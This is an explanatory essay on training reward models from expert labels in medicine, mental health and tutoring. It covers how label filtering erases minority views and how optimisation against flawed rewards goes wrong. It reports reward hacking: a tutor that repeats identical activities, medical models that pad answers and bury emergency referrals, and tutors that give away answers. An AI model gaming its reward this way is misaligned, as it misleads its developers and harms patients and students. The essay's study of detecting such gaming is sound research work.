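*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* presents a reward model that describes each answer with a small number of features that can only add to the score. It treats the features and their weights as uncertain. Training pushes features with little support towards zero, which should discourage the model from relying on accidental patterns such as length. On difficult pairs where the worse answer was longer, the correlation between reward and length was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary reward model.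 The method has no step for identifying wrong labels, but with 40% of 40,000 labels wrong, it improved on the ordinary model by up to 16.7%.

This model, trained on 1,000 examples, scored as well on RewardBench as an ordinary one trained on 20,000. This is the most important result for expert data, because a developer could realistically buy 1,000 physician comparisons. However, the ordinary model was a weak baseline, reaching only 64.5% even with 40,000 examples.

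### What filtering discards

A filter can't distinguish a careless label from a principled minority view, because both conflict with most labels on similar items. Of 100 votes on the two replies to the hopeless user, about 53 favour the warm reply and 47 the direct one. Suppose a filter drops the 30 votes that fit the reward model worst. If the model already scores the warm reply slightly higher, all 30 will be votes for the direct reply. That leaves 53 votes against 17, so the reward model is trained as if 76% of experts preferred the warm reply. In a larger batch with many easy pairs, the filter might drop the votes on both sides, since no vote on a near-tie fits well, and the reward model would then get no data on which reply experts prefer.

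The researchers' own examples suggest this would happen. *Two Minds Better Than One* describes the pairs with the most erratic training losses as "ambiguous" and counts them as noise, although manual inspection showed that people find the replies in some of these pairs hard to tell apart. Pan and colleagues give an example in which one reply offers practical help and the other emphasises empathy and reassurance. They accept that both are appropriate, but define the practical reply as the true preference and treat a vote for the empathetic one as an error. Psychiatrists who disagree about how directive a chatbot should be might well disagree about which of these replies is better.

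*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) warns that discarding ambiguous examples leaves mostly easy ones in the training set, which weakens a medical reward model near the boundary between good and bad answers. Most answers from a policy that already gives competent medical advice will fall near that boundary.

### Artificial errors and real experts

All the gains reported for corrected losses and robust reward models come from general-purpose data, and in many of the tests, researchers added the errors themselves. Those tests show that the methods can correct errors similar to those they were designed for. The results don't show how the methods would perform on labels from physicians or teachers, who disagree because of slips, missing information and differing standards. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that its filter may fail when errors follow a regular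 pattern, as they would if raters applied different standards.

The studies of real experts did not test these training methods. Researchers have long applied the Dawid-Skene model to clinicians' ratings, and Pullin and colleagues use it for anaesthetists assessing patients and dentists assessing teeth. But those analyses estimate the labels and the raters' accuracy without training a reward model. Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers preserve the psychiatrists' disagreement, but they didn't train a model to test that advice. They add that about 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialist task, so a few experts' standards can have a large effect on how it behaves.

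Researchers could compare these methods directly and fairly simply by training reward models on the same physicians' labels with and without each method, then testing them on new answers marked by a different panel. They would need to report results separately for each school of opinion, since a method that suppresses the minority opinion could still score well against the majority.

### Keeping the disagreement

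The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to train on the proportion of annotators who preferred each reply. Three of the four annotators preferred the guiding question as a reply to Jason's problem, so a soft label would set the target at 0.75, whereas a majority vote would set it at 1. With the Bradley-Terry loss, using the soft label is mathematically the same as training on the four votes separately. Soft labels therefore improve on majority votes but add nothing for a developer who already uses every individual vote.

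Soft labels also need more raters than most expert datasets have. With two raters, the only possible targets are 0, 0.5 and 1. If 75% of teachers prefer the guiding question, two randomly chosen teachers will both prefer it 56% of the time, split 38% of the time and both prefer the hint 6% of the time. Even an accurate soft label leaves out the reason for the split. A target of 0.5 could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two groups firmly hold opposite views.

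A reward model that predicts a distribution of scores can distinguish a reply that everyone finds mediocre from one that half of experts find excellent and half find dangerous. The distribution should have one peak in the middle for the first reply and a peak at each end for the second. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests a model of this kind against repeated human ratings and finds that it predicts several peaks more often on examples where raters disagree more. The test used real disagreements, but on general-purpose data. The model learns the shape of the distribution from individual ratings, so a developer who stores only each reply's average score can't train it.

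Training a separate reward model for each rater preserves the most information about disagreement, because it also shows who holds which view. The psychiatrists' data would allow three models, each trained on only 360 replies, which is very few. Splitting 3,000 comparisons among 20 physicians would leave 150 for each model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a compromise in which all raters share one model and each rater's characteristics adjust it along a few common dimensions. A physician might then need to provide only enough ratings to show, for example, how cautious she is and how much she values warmth.

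Grouping raters into schools of practice and training a model for each would reduce the data needed, but only if such schools exist. Three psychiatrists with different outlooks are too few to show how many schools psychiatry has. Each model would also learn its raters' mistakes as well as their principles. Asking raters to judge some replies twice would help separate the two, since a rater should apply the same principles the second time but usually won't repeat a slip.

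### Choosing between the standards

A chatbot has to give the user who feels hopeless a single reply, so someone must still decide how to combine the experts' scores. In the invented example, 60% of experts prefer the warm reply by 2 points and 40% prefer the direct reply by 6. A majority vote selects the warm reply, but averaging the score differences across all experts selects the direct one.

A cautious developer might instead choose the reply with the best worst score. This is harder than it sounds, because Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero. If she sets the direct reply to zero for both groups, the warm reply's worst score is −6 and the direct one wins. If she sets the warm reply to zero, the direct reply's worst score is −2 and the warm one wins. She can avoid the problem by comparing what each choice would cost each group:

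| Reply chosen | Loss for the 60% | Loss for the 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0 | 6 |
| Direct | 2 | 0 |

The direct question about suicide has the smaller maximum loss, so a cautious rule selects it even though most experts prefer the other reply. The comparison of losses still depends on a point meaning the same to both groups, which preference comparisons alone can't establish. Asking experts to rate how much harm each reply could do would give the rule a firmer basis.

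Separate reward models also let a developer look for a reply that satisfies both groups. A reply that acknowledges the user's distress and then asks about suicide might score well with everyone, but a pooled reward gives little indication that such a reply is needed. A cautious rule risks letting every school of thought add its own safeguards, until the reply has so many warnings that the user closes the chat. One of the psychiatrists would count that as a failure, so a cautious rule also has to account for the danger of driving people away.

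If the developer doesn't make this choice openly, the training method determines the outcome by default. For mental health, it would be better to involve clinicians and people who have been suicidal, as Spring Health did when designing its rating form. A user in distress can't reasonably be asked to choose a clinical standard. Tutoring allows more freedom, because a school could choose whether its tutor favours guiding questions or direct hints, and a teacher could change the setting for a student who is stuck.

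## What happens when a model is optimised against the flawed signal

A reward can score ordinary answers roughly correctly and still be a poor target for training. Training steers the policy towards answers that score well, which include both good answers and answers that the reward overrates. The overrated answers matter more as optimisation gets stronger.

The simplest kind of search is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n candidate answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the score adds an independent random error with the same standard deviation. On average, half of the winner's score then comes from quality and half from error.

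The last column of the table assumes a different kind of error. The score is exactly right for 99 replies in 100, but the remaining reply has a fault that raises its score, such as a long list of advice that hides the warning to call an ambulance. Its true quality is −2, but its score is 4.

| Candidates | Winner's score, random errors | Winner's true quality, random errors | Winner's true quality, one overrated fault |
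|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −0.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.81 |

With random errors, only half of the apparent gain is real, but the answers still improve. The consistent error does little damage among ten candidates, because the faulty reply rarely appears. Among 100 candidates, the faulty reply wins 63% of the time, and among 1,000 it wins 97%. A developer who had checked the score on 50 random replies would more likely than not have seen no faulty reply.

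### Early measurements of over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect with a "gold" reward model standing in for human raters. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, and the researchers then optimised policies against the smaller models. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, although the smaller model's score kept improving. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

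$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and how much data it was trained on. Answer quality peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and further training makes the answers worse. Larger policies gave better answers overall but over-optimised by about as much as smaller ones.

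Developers can't avoid the problem by leaving out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted results from methods such as direct preference optimisation when quality was measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

Scarce labels lower the ceiling. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable performance grows roughly as

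$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, letting the policy move further gains nothing. The natural logarithm of 3,000 is 8.0 and that of 300,000 is 12.6, so a hundred times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only about a quarter. The formula leaves out constants, so it can't tell a developer exactly when to stop.

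In all these experiments a language model supplied the judgments, so the policies were exploiting an imperfect copy of a single standard. Policies have more flaws to exploit when experts disagree or when the score omits something they care about.

### The tutor that repeated its best move

The clearest case in teaching comes from an October 2026 experiment by Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, who built an index of how well a lesson plan suits its learner. A tutor reads a short description of a learner and plans five activities. For each activity, it chooses how complex the content should be, what kind of mental work to set, how much support to give, how the student should engage, and which disciplinary approach to take. Each of these five decisions has four options, which for support range from directive guidance to leaving the student largely independent.

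Tables based on learning theory give each choice in the plan a value from −1 to +1, depending on conditions such as what the learner already knows. The index is the average of the plan's 25 values.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview planned lessons for 2,000 invented learners and averaged +0.29. The researchers chose the 30 lowest-scoring cases for correction and kept the eight highest-scoring as unchanged controls. Gemini's weights are closed, so they instead trained Qwen3-32B on 589 cases, including the 30 chosen for correction. Each decision in the training targets was the one with the highest value for that learner.

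Thirty-one educators rated the plans from 1 to 5 before and after the correction, without knowing which had changed. All had a degree in education and were taking a graduate programme on AI and education. On the 30 corrected cases, the index rose from +0.05 to +0.42, while the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Ratings of the controls hardly changed.

The tuned model had learned to repeat itself. In every case, including 200 it had never seen, it made the same five decisions in all five activities. This is exactly what the index rewards. Let $f(a_t, c)$ be the value of the choices in activity $t$ for a learner in conditions $c$:

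$$S = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5} f(a_t, c)$$

The conditions stay the same throughout the lesson and no term compares one activity with another, so the best choice for the first activity is also the best for all five. Suppose that, for a beginner, directive guidance scores 0.8, lighter support 0.4 and coaching 0. Support is meant to be withdrawn as the student learns, but a plan that does this, with directive guidance twice, lighter support once and coaching twice, averages 0.40. A plan that gives directive guidance all five times averages 0.80.

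Better values for the individual choices wouldn't solve this. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz rescored the plans as if the learner advanced during the lesson. Repetition was then no longer generally optimal, but the corrected plans still scored slightly higher on the index than the originals, 0.34 against 0.27.

The average also hid a loss of adaptation in one decision. The tuned model gave all 200 unseen learners the same type of mental work, repeated practice. The score for that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall index rose because the other four decisions scored higher.

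When nearly every plan seemed good, the educators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0. It rose to 0.27 once they rated obviously weaker plans alongside the unchanged controls. A panel that shows almost no agreement on good outputs can therefore still detect a serious decline.

### How far the tutoring result goes

The researchers trained the model to imitate targets they had worked out in advance, rather than using reinforcement learning. The experiment shows what kind of lesson the index favours most. A tutor trained with reinforcement learning might take a long time to reach that lesson, or a limit on its drift might stop it earlier.

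Part of the fall in ratings may come from the wording. The training targets took their descriptions from a bank of 100 stock phrases, and the tuned model copied these almost word for word, so its plans stopped referring to the particular learner. Educators who named repetition as the weakest aspect of a corrected plan gave it 2.2 on average, but those who named something else still gave only 3.2. Some in the second group may have noticed the repetition too, but most of the drop from 4.46 still appears among them.

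The change of model is another possible cause. The original plans came from Gemini and the corrected ones from Qwen, and no educator rated plans from the untuned Qwen. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz point out that the two models had nearly equal index scores and varied their activities equally before training. But the educators' ratings had shown no relation to the index, so similar scores are weak evidence that educators would have liked the two models' plans equally. Qwen's own descriptions referred to the learner about as often as Gemini's, which is more reassuring.

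The missing relation between the index and educators' ratings also complicates the paper's main conclusion, that a valid measure can be unsafe to optimise. Before any training, educators gave an average of 4.46 to the 30 plans that scored lowest on the index and 4.39 to the eight that scored highest. A relation would have been hard to detect because 90% of ratings were 4 or 5, but the index may never have measured what these educators valued. This uncertainty doesn't affect the argument about repetition, which follows from the formula.

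### Medical models trained on rubrics

Medical rubrics, like the index, are usually a weighted average of separately judged items. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model with rubrics on HealthBench conversations, it scored 35.9% on held-out ones, compared with 23.9% when trained on a judge's unaided rating. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised the latter score to 31.7%, so part of the rubrics' advantage came from having a good answer to compare with. Training with physician-written rubrics gave 34.8%, no better than with model-written ones. GPT-4o-mini, rather than physicians, graded the answers for all these scores, using physicians' criteria.

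Later work casts doubt on what such scores mean. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as the judge. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and the researchers recorded the share that all three rejected. This share grew from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge.

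The judges' mistakes followed a few patterns. They gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, implied a claim without stating it, or only mentioned the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls a similar failure "vacuous credit", where a judge gives a high score for information or action that the answer doesn't contain.

Training with the stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without one. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

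Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics leave out. Criteria for what an answer should include carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for correctness or for what an answer must avoid carried 8.6%. It's much harder to list every way an answer could ramble or mislead than to list the facts it should mention. As training went on, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

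*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and attributed it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B against medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. Its score on the criteria written for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were held out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters. The answer failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that long text not bury the referral.

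The researchers identified the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while removing the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by leaving out that advice and naming one more item.

Their remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only when the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, with three on the emergency, four on self-care and three on follow-up. Answer A meets all three emergency criteria and one criterion in each other group. Answer B meets two criteria in every group. Under a plain sum, B wins by 0.6 to 0.5. With grouping, A scores 0.3 and B scores 0. But an answer that ignored the emergency and completed the other two groups would score 0.7, so success in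 some groups can still make up for failure in a more serious one.

The full method also rewrites each group's description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It raised the score on the held-out criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Asking the judge for one overall rating with the whole checklist in view did about as well, at 36.7. Limiting the length of answers recovered almost none of the lost score.

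The two explanations are compatible. Changing how the points are added up, while keeping the same requirements, recovered a little over a third of the loss, so the method of adding them matters. But most of the loss remained, and the improved model still wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's. Extra material still raised the score, as expected under Mahmoud and colleagues' account.

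Imitation worked much better here than in the tutoring experiment. A model trained to copy the example answers supplied with the rubrics scored 66.3 on the held-out criteria, well above the untrained model, although its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. Whether imitation is safe or harmful seems to depend on how the targets were produced. Here they were whole answers, whereas in the tutoring experiment they were the choices that maximised an index.

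### Padding, disclaimers and needless tests

Padding is the best-documented side effect in these studies, and the evidence on disclaimers is weaker. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a model can satisfy safety criteria by adding stock warnings. This is plausible given the incentives, but it isn't a count of needless disclaimers. On over-caution, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that recommending an unwarranted high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points, so training gave the model no reason to avoid such tests and hardly any reason to add them.

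Language models graded the trained models' answers in both studies. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel had matched human graders about as well as the graders matched each other, but this may not hold for answers from models trained to satisfy a judge. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which presents its rubrics as an effective alternative to human-written ones in training, names reward hacking as a risk and leaves human validation to future work. Physicians might rate the long answers even lower than the judges did, or might value some of the extra detail.

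### Tutors trained with simulated students

Reinforcement learning for tutors has a more direct measure of success, because the reward can depend on whether a simulated student solves the problem afterwards. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, combined the student's success rate with a penalty for poor teaching:

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

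Here $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of the student's attempts that are correct after the lesson, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if every LLM judgment accepts the teaching and 0 otherwise. Suppose a student gets 100% of her attempts right after a tutor gives away the answer, and 70% after a tutor guides her. With no penalty, the tutor who gives away the answer gets the higher reward. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, that tutor's reward drops to 0.5, below the guiding tutor's 0.7.

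| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate | Lessons that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| $\lambda = 1.0$ | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without the penalty, the tutor learned to give away answers. With it, the tutor still helped the student more than the untrained model did and usually gave away fewer answers. A judge from a different model family counted the giveaways, which makes the improvement more credible. But Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did not test their tutors with real students, and solving a problem right after a lesson on it doesn't test lasting learning.

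*PEARL* provides better confirmation. Training raised its tutor's average score from an outside judge from 69.1 to 84.2. Experienced teachers who compared whole dialogues blind preferred the trained tutor to the untrained model 66% of the time, counting ties as half. They also preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to the trained tutor, as did the outside judge.

Training still produced padding. When reinforcement learning began, the average dialogue grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7 while the reward model's score rose from 81.5 to 88.6. The developers noticed this and added a penalty for unnecessary turns, which the reward hadn't covered. The average fell back to 6.9 rounds, and the overall score rose slightly.

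*StudentSim* (2026) trained a tutor to explain chess positions, with a reward based on how good a move a simulated student made after reading the explanation. Human raters also rated this tutor higher for accuracy, guidance and personalisation than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. Chess is an unusually favourable case because a program can grade every move precisely, so the result may not carry over to subjects without such a grader.

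These ratings confirm that readers found the dialogues better, but none of the three studies measured what real students learned.

### Disagreement or omission

Training can go badly because experts disagree or because the score omits something they agree on. The tutoring index and the medical rubrics are mainly examples of the second problem. Teachers argue about when to withdraw support, but few would defend the same activity five times in a row. Physicians disagreed on about a quarter of HealthBench's marks for emergency referrals, but hardly any would want the referral buried under two thousand characters of other advice.

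More raters won't help when the score omits a quality, because nobody was asked about it. Robust reward models correct wrong labels, so they can't help either when no label refers to that quality. The developer has to add it to the score, as *PEARL* did.

Optimisation does a different kind of damage when experts disagree, by turning a narrow majority into a nearly fixed rule. In the invented case of the hopeless user, 53% of pooled votes favoured the warm reply and 47% the direct question about suicide, a reward gap of only 0.12. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the warm reply by

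$$e^{0.12/\beta}$$

If the two replies start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.05, the trained chatbot gives the warm reply 92% of the time. With a weaker penalty of 0.01, it gives the warm reply practically every time. Users would hardly ever see the other reply, even though nearly half of the votes favoured it.

No experiment here isolates this second kind of harm. Researchers could isolate it by training separate policies on the labels of two schools of psychiatrists and having each school rate both policies. If both schools disliked a policy, the reward had probably left something out, but if each preferred the policy trained on its own labels, the harm would come from the disagreement between them.

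### Checks before, during and after training

Some checks take very little effort because they come before training. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend working out and publishing what would get a perfect score. For their index, the answer was five identical activities, which would have exposed the flaw. When nobody can calculate the best answer, a developer can edit ordinary answers, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does, and check whether adding padding raises the reward and whether removing a warning lowers it.

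Limiting the optimisation during training is less dependable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. Similarly, in the medical experiment with Qwen3-4B, the penalty protected the held-out score only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much. Stopping early is also difficult, because when the researchers retrained that model, its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

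Mahmoud and colleagues propose an easily computed signal for when to stop training. They measure whether the policy, without seeing the rubric, has become more likely to write the answers it would write if shown the rubric. This signal and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, while GPT-4o-mini's score never showed that training had gone too far. But the signal tracks how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

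Using several judges helps only if they can make different mistakes. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues required four judgments to agree, but all four came from one model given two prompts twice each. Mahmoud and colleagues used three panel members from different companies, but with the rubric they still favoured answers that they judged worse without it. Developers should therefore vary what they ask the judges as well as which judges they use.

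Judges without a rubric can reach nearly opposite conclusions. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared trained and untrained models on science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model 1% of the time and another preferred it 90% of the time. Disagreement this large is a good reason for the developer to ask people instead.

The most direct check is still to have experts provide new ratings of the trained model's answers. At five minutes each, 200 blind comparisons would take about 17 hours and cost roughly $1,800 to $4,200 at the rates Mercor advertises for physicians. If the experts had no preference, the share favouring the trained model would usually fall within seven points of 50%, so a preference as strong as the teachers' 66% for *PEARL* would be easy to distinguish from chance.

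The comparison should include the same model before training, which the tutoring experiment did not include. Experts should also describe what is wrong with an answer in their own words, since a fixed list of criteria may omit the same things as the reward. The educators' comments, for example, revealed the monotony.

Developers of tutoring models can also track what students do with feedback. In the programming course studied by Niousha and colleagues, students' helpfulness ratings were more closely associated with whether they used the feedback, and used it correctly, than with the feedback's scores for good teaching. Developers still need a delayed test of what students can do alone.
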